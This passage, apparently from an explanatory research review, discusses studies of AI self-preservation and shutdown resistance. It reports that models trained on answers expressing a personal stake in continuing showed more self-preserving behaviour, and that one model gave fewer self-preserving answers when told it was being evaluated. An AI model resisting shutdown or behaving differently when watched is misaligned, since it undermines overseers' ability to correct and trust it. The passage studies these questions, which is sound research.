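Researchers have tried parts of this separately. The DeepMind team moved the shutdown to the end of the task, and Migliarini and colleagues offered a better replacement. Earlier work suggests that later training also matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. The 2026 paper tested another model from that year, the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B, and warns that choosing to keep running doesn't demonstrate a motive.

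*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the text explanation. The researchers further trained models on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In some answers, the model spoke as if it had a personal stake in continuing, while in others it recommended continuing only because a shutdown would lose useful work. They then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios, such as working as a university help-desk assistant during a change of systems. Self-preserving behaviour was strongest after training on a set of answers that included the personal stake.

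So text can teach a model to act as if its survival matters, even in situations the text didn't cover. But the researchers wrote this text for that purpose, and it was about AI. To show that ordinary human writing has the same effect, someone would have to train matched models with and without writing about the fear of death, give them the same post-training, and then make the other changes in the table. Nobody appears to have done this.

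The experiment would also need more than 400 trials per condition, rather than six, to reliably detect a fall in resistance from 10% to 5%. Researchers would have to check whether the models recognised that they were being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate of self-preserving answers fell from 33.2% to 19.7%.
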